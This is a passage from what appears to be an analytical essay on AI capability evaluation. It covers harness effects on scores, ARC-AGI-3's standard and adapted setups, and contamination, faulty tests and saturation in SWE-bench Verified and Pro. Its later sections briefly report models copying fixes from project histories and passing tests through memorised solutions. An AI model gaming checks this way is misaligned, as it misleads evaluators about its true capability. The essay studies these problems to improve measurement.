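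METR says its adaptations of the two products were still rough and that extra prompts telling the agent not to give up early might have helped moderately. It also notes that it tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained for such work and which might use Codex much better. METR doubts that this version would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would matter for a warning, because at version 1.1's growth rate it would bring every threshold 131 days closer.

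The GPT-5 result is also weak evidence about plain harnesses, since Triframe is more elaborate than Codex. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. METR had picked the better of its two harnesses for each model, so the critics were partly wrong about what METR had measured.

The test is fairly good evidence that METR did not miss a large gain for these two models on these tasks. It cannot rule out a moderate gain, because horizon estimates near the top of METR's range are so uncertain. METR's earlier experiments are at least as useful for judging the trend. METR had tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement in any of them. If Claude Code had helped each new Claude model more than the last, its advantage should have become visible by Opus 4.5.

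### Why an average correction fails

An evaluator who knows that one harness gives higher scores than another might subtract the average difference. But suppose that an old and a new model score as follows in a simple harness and in an elaborate one:

| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 40 |
| New model | 50 | 62 |
| Gain | 10 | 22 |

The elaborate harness adds 6 points on average. Subtracting 6 from both of its scores gives 34 and 56, so the gain is still 22. The gain differs between the two harnesses because the elaborate one raises the new model's score by 12 points and the old model's not at all. This unequal effect is the model-harness interaction, and no correction that treats all models alike can remove it.

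If the models came out a year apart and a threshold lies at 70 points, a straight line through the simple harness's scores reaches it in two years, while one through the elaborate harness's scores reaches it in just over four months. The higher starting score of 62 would alone cut the warning to almost 10 months, assuming growth of 10 points a year. The elaborate harness's faster growth shortens it further.

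The same change of harness can substantially raise one model's score and lower another's. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code and Kimi K3 6.6 higher, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 lower and Seed2.1 Pro 5.6 lower. The average difference is less than 0.1 points, so the two harnesses would look interchangeable from the average alone.

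The interaction between model and harness can also change with the tasks. Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code than in Codex on the scientific tasks, but 5 points worse on the *Harness-Bench* tasks. On *Harness-Bench*, its gap to GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.5 points in OpenCode and 11.6 in Claude Code. Yao and colleagues measure interaction by comparing each score with the score predicted from the model's and harness's averages. Kimi K3 averages 66.0 across the seven harnesses, Claude Code averages 65.9 across the ten models, and the overall average is 65.0. Without interaction, Kimi K3 in Claude Code should score about 66.0 + 65.9 − 65.0, or 67, but it scored 60.

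Some apparent interaction between harness and model comes from measuring scores in percentages. Suppose a harness doubles every model's odds of success. A weak model rises from 10% to 18%, and a stronger one from 50% to 67%. The stronger model gains about twice as many percentage points, but both gain the same amount on the scale of item response theory, which uses the logarithm of the odds. The harness would therefore shift a trend on that scale without changing its slope. An evaluator should check for interaction on the same scale as the trend.

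### How far harnesses agree on rankings

In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well different harnesses agree about which models are better. They used almost 30,000 runs from HAL, covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. They worked with the logarithm of the odds, so the problem with percentages does not arise. For each benchmark they split the variation in results into parts and calculated:

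ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + X + E/n)

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models being better at some tasks than at others, X is the variance from the model-harness interaction, E is the unexplained variance, and n is the number of tasks. A value of 1 means that two harnesses would rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is almost useless for predicting the other. The formula leaves out any average advantage of one harness over another, because a boost that all models share cannot change their order.

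Agreement was 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 (0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks involve using websites. With many tasks, the terms divided by n become small and ρ is roughly M/(M + X), so a value of 0.151 means that the interaction is more than five times as large as the lasting differences between models. These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses and none had more than three.

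Harnesses can rank models in much the same order while giving them very different scores. The benchmark with the best agreement, for example, is also the one that Claude Code suddenly solved, and Ndzomga's predictions on GAIA also suggested this pattern. Hardy and colleagues confirm that scores were much less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. This is a problem for early warning because a threshold is a level of performance, which rankings don't measure.

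Adding tasks does little to help. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks give a more precise measurement of the same pairings of model and harness, but no information about how the models would do in another harness. Testing in more harnesses provides that information, and averaging over k of them shrinks the interaction from X to X/k. For Online-Mind2Web, averaging over five would raise the reliability from about 0.15 to almost 0.5.

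Hardy and colleagues also found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. They estimate an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models do in which tasks get solved. This matters for anchor tasks because analysts look for drift by checking whether some anchors have become easier relative to the rest. A new harness with a better file editor could make only the editing tasks easier, so that they looked as if they had leaked. Similarly, reading questions in the 1986 NAEP test seemed harder after they had moved to a different place in the booklet.

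### When a fixed harness preserves the trend

A fixed harness preserves the growth rate as long as it lowers the scores of every model generation equally, by the same factor for time horizons and by the same number of points for an index. But it can lower the scores of newer generations more or less than those of older ones.

A plain harness can exaggerate progress if newer models need less help. In CAIS's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Codex's advantage over Terminus-2 fell from 25% for GPT-5 to 4% for GPT-5.4, so Terminus-2 shows more progress between these models than Codex does. Part of that progress is that the newer model copes better without specialised tools. This is a real improvement, but it would matter little to an attacker who already used GPT-5 in Codex. *Harness-Bench* reports a similar pattern, with the scores of its stronger models varying less between harnesses.

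A harness can also hide progress by doing the difficult work for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically. On one task, seven models of very different strength submitted identical data in this harness. When the researchers left these steps to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, four models scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. A developer might reasonably build such a harness to make weak models useful, but if evaluators kept it for later generations, scores would stay almost flat even as the models improved.

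Fixed limits can also reduce newer models' performance. An old harness may allow too few steps for a model that can work for hours, or cut too much from its memory. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, the harness replaced a command's results with a notice before the model received them. Such losses probably hurt performance more on long tasks, where newer models have most of their advantage. Developers may also train new models to rely on tools that an older harness lacks, which could cause failures like Qwen's in Goose.

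Evaluators can check for these problems by running one old and one new model in both the fixed harness and a recent alternative. In the example above, the elaborate harness adds 12 points for the new model and 0 for the old one, so the interaction is 12 points. This estimate combines four scores. If each had an independent margin of error of ±3.6 points, as Opus 4.5's score does on Scale's leaderboard, the margin for the interaction would be ±7.2 points. Using the same tasks in all four runs removes some of that error, but a check with several hundred tasks could still miss an interaction of a few points, and in the example's simple harness, 5 points is half a year of progress.

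## ARC-AGI-3: a standard setup beside an adapted one

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, runs some models on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses and publishes both scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. One harness is the same for every model, and the other uses memory features that the model's developer designed.

### Games without instructions

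The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so outside knowledge should help little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

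Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for a yearly competition.

The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. For each level the model completes, it is:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human move count is roughly the median among testers who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first level of every such game, in twice the human number of moves, scores 1.7%. One that completes only the first three levels, matching the human move count on each, scores 40%.

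### One harness for every model

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every model received the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize called this testing without a harness, but a program still had to relay the model's moves to the game and control how much of the earlier play the model could see.

ARC Prize wanted to compare models from different companies on equal terms and to avoid crediting a model with its harness designer's ideas. To show how much a harness can raise a score, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Official scores therefore use only hidden games. Results from other harnesses go on a community leaderboard. Contributors report these scores themselves, and ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them, according to its testing policy.

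The *ARC-AGI-3* paper supports this choice with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

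The harness carried over to at least one new game, since TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had used. ARC Prize, however, concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves. The model's score of zero in the standard setup did not indicate that a better way to consult its own records would let it nearly solve the game.

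Later competition results also weaken the conclusion. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics card. The system's agents tested guesses about each game and saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files.

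### From 0.5% to 81% in under eight months

The scores below are for hidden games. They come from the launch paper, Faisal, and ARC Prize's pages, including *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the dated list in *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
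| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores from before July gave almost no indication of how high later ones would be. The best score tripled from 0.5% in late March to 1.5% at the start of June. If it had kept tripling at that pace, it would have reached about 7% in early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

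The July result from GPT-5.6 Sol would have changed the forecast. A straight line through the June and July scores, on the log-odds scale of item response theory, reaches 50% in early September. This forecast is fairly good, but it gives less than two months' warning and rests on two models from different companies. The same line gives a score of 14% for 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and 96% for the date of Fable 5.2.

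The scoring rule helps explain the slow start, because a model earns very little until it completes later levels efficiently. Recordings of the games showed progress sooner. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7*, ARC Prize found that models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out the general rule. Opus 4.7 needed 136 moves to finish the first level of one game and never stated the game's rule. A month later, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Opus 4.8 found the rule by the fifth frame and finished the level in 24 moves. This was a sign of improvement, but nobody could have used it to calculate when a model would cross a capability threshold.

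In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a special-purpose harness scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. The results were self-reported and covered only public games. When a game went badly, the team also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 13.3% on the same games in the standard setup, which was another reason to suspect that the official scores greatly understated what the models could do.

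### How standard was the standard setup?

The setup changed during the series. In June, ARC Prize revised the prompt because GPT and Gemini models were replying with only an action and no visible reasoning. A model could carry reasoning into its next turn only by writing it in its reply, so these models carried none forward. The new prompt stated that the reply text would carry over.

ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so nobody knows how much of the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.4% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the new prompt. The Claude scores are a useful comparison because ARC Prize had not seen the same problem in other companies' models. Claude scores also rose, from 0.5% to 30.2% between March and July, so the new prompt is unlikely to explain most of the overall trend.

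Spending and reasoning effort also varied. ARC Prize's policy allows $10,000 per run, but GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098. Astra scored 62.7% at the "max" level of reasoning effort, while ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at "high" because time was short. The policy calls for a single run per score, so chance affects the results by an unknown amount.

The hidden games may have drifted too. ARC Prize has to send them to the servers of developers, who agree not to keep them, and it looks for leaks by comparing public and hidden scores. The launch paper described the public games as easier, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.5% on the hidden ones. The current policy describes the public games as harder than the hidden games used for commercial models. ARC Prize does not explain the reversal, which could come from a leak or from a change in which kinds of game models find difficult.

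Training on similar games could also raise scores. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' numerical colour code although the prompt had not mentioned it.

### What the adapted setup changed

The adapted setup followed a complaint from OpenAI. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI pointed out that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

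OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize then added a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses such features. It leaves the model's weights and the games unchanged and adds no game strategies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort:

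| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in the adapted setup, compared with 70.3% in the standard one. Any paying developer could close this 30-point elicitation gap by turning on the same features.

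The size of the gap is harder to interpret. It fell from 37 points for GPT-6 Astra to 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the adapted score had almost no room to rise, so the gap had to shrink as the standard score improved. The gap also varies with reasoning effort, from 36 points at max to 80 at low for GPT-6 Astra. These games can last hundreds of moves, so forgetting hurts scores more than usual, and the same settings would probably matter much less on a short task.

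Comparing the two generations on the log-odds scale partly avoids the ceiling problem. At max effort, the changes multiplied the odds by about 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 42 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from public games and OpenAI's own harness. If it is approximately right, the standard setup lowered the scores of newer OpenAI models more than those of older ones, so the standard series understated how fast OpenAI's models were improving.

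### Does the standard setup favour some models?

Even a minimal harness involves choices. One is to discard private reasoning between turns, which hurts models that do most of their thinking in private. Astra's results fit this. In the standard setup, it did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a low level of it, probably because without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in the reply, where it could read it on the next turn.

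The choice of setup also changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup and loses by 2 in the adapted one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Claude's interface already had.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits but that general settings available to all customers are fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and cost are reported. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness as a common basis for comparison, and believes that a future system with general human-level ability should succeed even with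 that harness.

The objection weakens the rankings more than the trend. A setup that suits Claude better can still be used to track each company's progress, provided the disadvantage to other companies' models stays about the same. From March to November, the standard scores rose from 0.5% to 81.2% for Anthropic and from 0.2% to 70.3% for OpenAI, so switching between companies doesn't explain the steep rise. OpenAI's true rate of improvement may have been higher than its scores show.

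### Keeping the two series apart

Publishing both scores lets readers use the standard one to compare generations and the adapted one to see what is already possible, as long as they do not mix the two. When GPT-6 came out, many reports compared its adapted 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models in the standard setup, and the other 37 come from changing GPT-6's setup.

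Readers could make the same mistake with the list in ARC Prize's *Results*. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column gives the standard score for Opus 5 in July, but the adapted scores for GPT-6, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 in later months. A trend drawn from that column would show models reaching human-level efficiency in September, when the best standard score was still 62.7%.

The standard series is also losing some of its original meaning. GPT-6 Astra solves almost everything when it can remember its reasoning, so the games themselves no longer limit it much. Further gains in the standard setup may mostly reflect better note-taking under restricted memory. That skill is useful, but an observer should not read the gains as equally large improvements in solving unfamiliar games. The adapted series can't measure these improvements either, because it has reached 100%. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to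 launch a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027.

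## SWE-bench Verified: how a fixed task set stops measuring

SWE-bench Verified has stayed more constant than ARC-AGI-3. Its 500 software-repair tasks have been public since August 2024, and since 2025 many models from competing companies have attempted them in the same small harness. The benchmark was also meant to help with early warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as part of the Preparedness Framework, in which completing software tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

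### 500 public tasks in one small harness

To choose the tasks, OpenAI had three software experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. The selection is narrow. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 231 tasks from Django, a tool for building websites, and 75 from sympy. If a model is unusually good at Django tasks, that affects almost half of its score.

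The harness is mini-SWE-agent, the command-line-only program that Gulati describes. The SWE-bench team labels each leaderboard result with the harness version. Versions 1 and 2 receive commands differently and also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Version 1 set it to zero where possible, and version 2 leaves it at the default.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran 84 models in mini-SWE-agent before it archived the benchmark in September 2026. Its results for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models include a breakdown by the time a human engineer would need:

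| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 1–4 hours (42 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 89% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 88% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 90% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | 90% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 74% |
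| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 90% |

The plain harness does not seem to have lowered these models' scores. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex, six points lower than in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.8 scored about three points lower in Claude Code.

Even so, the earlier trend predicted later scores poorly. Scores rose by about nine points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At that pace a model would have reached 95% around January 2027, but Claude Fable 5 did so in June 2026. Several companies' scores jumped at about the same time. Compared with their predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost 14 points, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained 13 and Grok 4.6 gained 9.

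Some of this was probably real progress, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply that summer. But Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't list the harness version, so a change to the harness could have contributed. The tasks had also been gradually changing, although nobody had rewritten them.

### Solutions in the training data

The tasks come from popular public projects, so AI developers can easily collect the bug reports and their repairs as training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for signs that models had trained on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, and used another model to judge how much they revealed beyond what the questions supplied. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the bug report for some tasks.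 Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task's text and repair, including line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI published examples but no estimate of how many tasks each model could recall.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how many of the benchmark's tasks have leaked to models. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model in small pieces, without showing it any code, and checked whether its replies contained details it had not yet seen. Every model tested showed clear evidence of a leak on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%.

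A model that remembers a task might have solved it anyway. Chen and colleagues tested how much familiarity matters by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions (Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it did. The four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them most. The same disguises did not lower scores on tasks written after the models' release, although the models needed more steps. The disguises therefore do not seem to make the repairs themselves much harder.

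The drop still does not measure the share of memorised answers. A model that knows Django's layout can find a bug faster, and this knowledge is useful to anyone who works with Django. The model may also recall some answers despite the disguise.

Familiarity distorts the growth rate mainly if its benefit varies between models or kinds of task. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that the benefit varies with difficulty. Removing tasks with signs of contamination lowered the scores of the top ten entries on the public leaderboard by at most 11.8% of their value, but on tasks of one to four hours, every entry lost more than 20%. Models also improved most on these longer tasks, from 26% for GPT-5 to 98% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

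### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI also found many of the tests defective. It gave its o3 model 64 attempts at every task and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair without that function fails.
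- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task had not asked for. One sympy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

OpenAI considered about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or engineer, so a model without inside knowledge should score no higher than about 84%. By September 2026, 16 models had exceeded that score in Vals AI's tests. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82.

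GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Models may have become better at guessing a project's conventions, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Memory probably helped too, since the model's written reasoning for one of the tasks included the fact that a setting the task required but didn't mention was introduced in Django 4.1.

Faulty tests exaggerate progress when later models pass them by recalling memorized solutions. GPT-5 solved 345 of the 500 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 481, a gain of 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 95% and 100% of the 418 sound tasks. If GPT-5 solved none of the 82 faulty tasks, it solved 83% of the sound ones, and the gain on those was only 13 to 17 points. GPT-5 probably solved some of the faulty tasks, which would make the distortion smaller. Both models' results on each task would give the exact figure.

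### Tests that accept wrong answers

Other tests are too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter ones for half the tasks. They looked for code that the existing tests never ran, and had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs to see which passed. The original tests had accepted 11,041 repairs from the 30 leading entries. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these, or 20%. In one Django task, 25 repairs worked only if the database password was already text, the only case the original test covered.

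The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. The second-place entry lost only 12 points and moved up to first. Lenient tests had therefore raised every score and also hidden differences between systems.

Earlier studies found a lower share of wrong repairs among those that passed. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites rates of 12.75% for an early GPT-4 system on the original SWE-bench and 7.8% for three systems on the Verified set. The studies used different checks, so these figures do not show that the problem has grown. Stricter tests can introduce new faults. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required features of the official repair.

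### Fixes left within reach

Project histories exposed fixes in SWE-bench Pro and could do the same in SWE-bench Verified, especially in command-line harnesses, where a model can use any command, as CAIS notes. Epoch AI deletes the later history before each run.

Such a loophole may have no effect for years. Early models that took few steps might never find the history, while a later model that searches a project thoroughly might. Scores would then rise even though the tasks, the harness and the models' ability to repair software had not changed.

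### Near 100%

When OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Later, in Vals AI's final results, the top seven models scored between 95% and 97%, a range of ten tasks. Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of tasks alone, so the order of those seven models is mostly uninformative.

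A growing share of the few remaining failures also comes from faults in the tasks. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", had estimated that 5–10% of tasks contain errors. A model that moves from 96% to 98% may only have learned what ten badly written tests require, even though halving its failures would be a large gain on the log-odds scale.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. Its search had found fewer signs of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete repair.

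The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. But in one task, a correct repair would fail because the tests required the program to treat "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of".

OpenAI came to a similar view later in 2026. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

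The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index in June, because some models had copied fixes from project histories. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, although neither model had changed. OpenAI has not named a new replacement and calls for experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing AI.

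### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined how often benchmarks stop separating the best models. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' own reports, and calculated a saturation index for each:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (an S of at least 0.7) in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of which had an S of at least 0.9.

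The index does not show why scores have bunched together. In February 2026, the top five models on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, which gives an S of 0.91. Vals AI's top five in September scored between 95.4% and 97.0%, which gives an S of 0.92. The first group still had more than 20 points left to gain, while the second had almost none. Akhtar and colleagues call the first situation stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. The formula also treats a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, or about 22 here, which makes models more likely to be classed as indistinguishable.

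Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 55% of those more than five years old were, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, although this difference by itself could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which falls as the number of tasks rises. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than those written by crowds of paid or volunteer contributors, but the crowd-written ones were also older. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference.

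Keeping the tasks private made no clear difference either, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is also weak evidence about leaks, because a private benchmark can saturate when models have learned to do its tasks, as a good benchmark should.

### Public or private anchors

Most of what is known about SWE-bench Verified's faults is known because the benchmark is public. OpenAI, university researchers and individual programmers could read the tasks, run the tests and publish objections. The LessWrong audit appeared months before OpenAI reached the same conclusion about SWE-bench Pro. But publishing the tasks also put them where developers gather training data.

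Private tasks avoid much of that exposure but limit outside scrutiny. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from business software that the company licensed from its owners. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of the tasks. Outsiders cannot check whether the rest are hard or merely have bad tests. OpenAI's first round of expert review missed faults in SWE-bench Verified that took at least six engineers per task to find, so a small private team could easily miss similar ones.

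One compromise is to let independent auditors inspect private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Another is to publish each batch of tasks once it is no longer used to measure the trend, so that readers can at least check past results.

### What the remedies cost the trend

ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden tasks to look for leaks. This works best if evaluators draw both sets from the same pool and measure both early. Keeping 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks secret would not have been enough, because their fixes were already public. Held-back tasks need private code, which is expensive, so private sets tend to be small. Real-SWE has ten tasks, with eight runs of each per model. If a model usually succeeds or fails on all eight runs of a task, a score of 38.8% has a standard error of about 15 points. A set this small could detect a large leak but not measure a growth rate.

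New tasks are another protection. The SWE-rebench benchmark collects recent repairs every month, but its difficulty changes with each batch. AI-Radar reported that GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort solved 51.0% of 48 tasks in the January 2026 results. The following month, the same model solved 64.4% of 57 new tasks, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. A reader who compared only the best score each month would have mistaken easier tasks for rapid progress.

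Scores from models tested on both batches can be used to correct for this. On the log-odds scale, scores for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax M2.5 all rose by 0.55 to 0.61, a fairly consistent estimate of how much easier the second batch was. GLM-5's score rose by 0.84, so a correction based on that model alone would have been wrong.

Replacing only some of the tasks at a time gives a second link between the old and new test versions, through the tasks that stay. Evaluators then have to run older models on each new batch, and errors accumulate with each link. If each link has an independent error of 2 points, four links have a combined error of about 4 points. Leaks usually make tasks easier, so the errors they cause are in the same direction and could add up to 8 points.

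Evaluators can also keep the old tasks and disguise them in a new way for each test, as Chen and colleagues did. This preserves the bugs while removing some of the advantage a model gets from memory. But the disguised set is a new version of the test and needs its own bridge study.

Dropping suspect tasks takes less work than replacing them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores. This makes one model's score more credible, but scores show a trend across models only if every model is scored on the same remaining tasks, and each developer may flag a different set. An evaluator also has to choose the rule for dropping tasks before seeing how it affects the results, because otherwise the choice could produce almost any growth rate.

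*BenchChecker* suggests that memorization matters most on hard tasks. If so, removing memorized tasks would also take out many of the hard ones, and SWE-bench Verified has only 45 tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. Strong models would then reach the maximum score even sooner. METR similarly ran short of long tasks.

All these corrections work better with results for each task than with a single percentage. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish these results, along with the test conditions and the models' answers. Its archive holds more than 10.7 million answers to about 160,000 questions. Full publication would expose more tasks to training, so private benchmarks might release only a code number and a pass or fail for each task. Outsiders could then find tasks that had suddenly become easier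 and recalculate the trend without them, but they could not tell whether the cause was a leak, a faulty test or a new skill.

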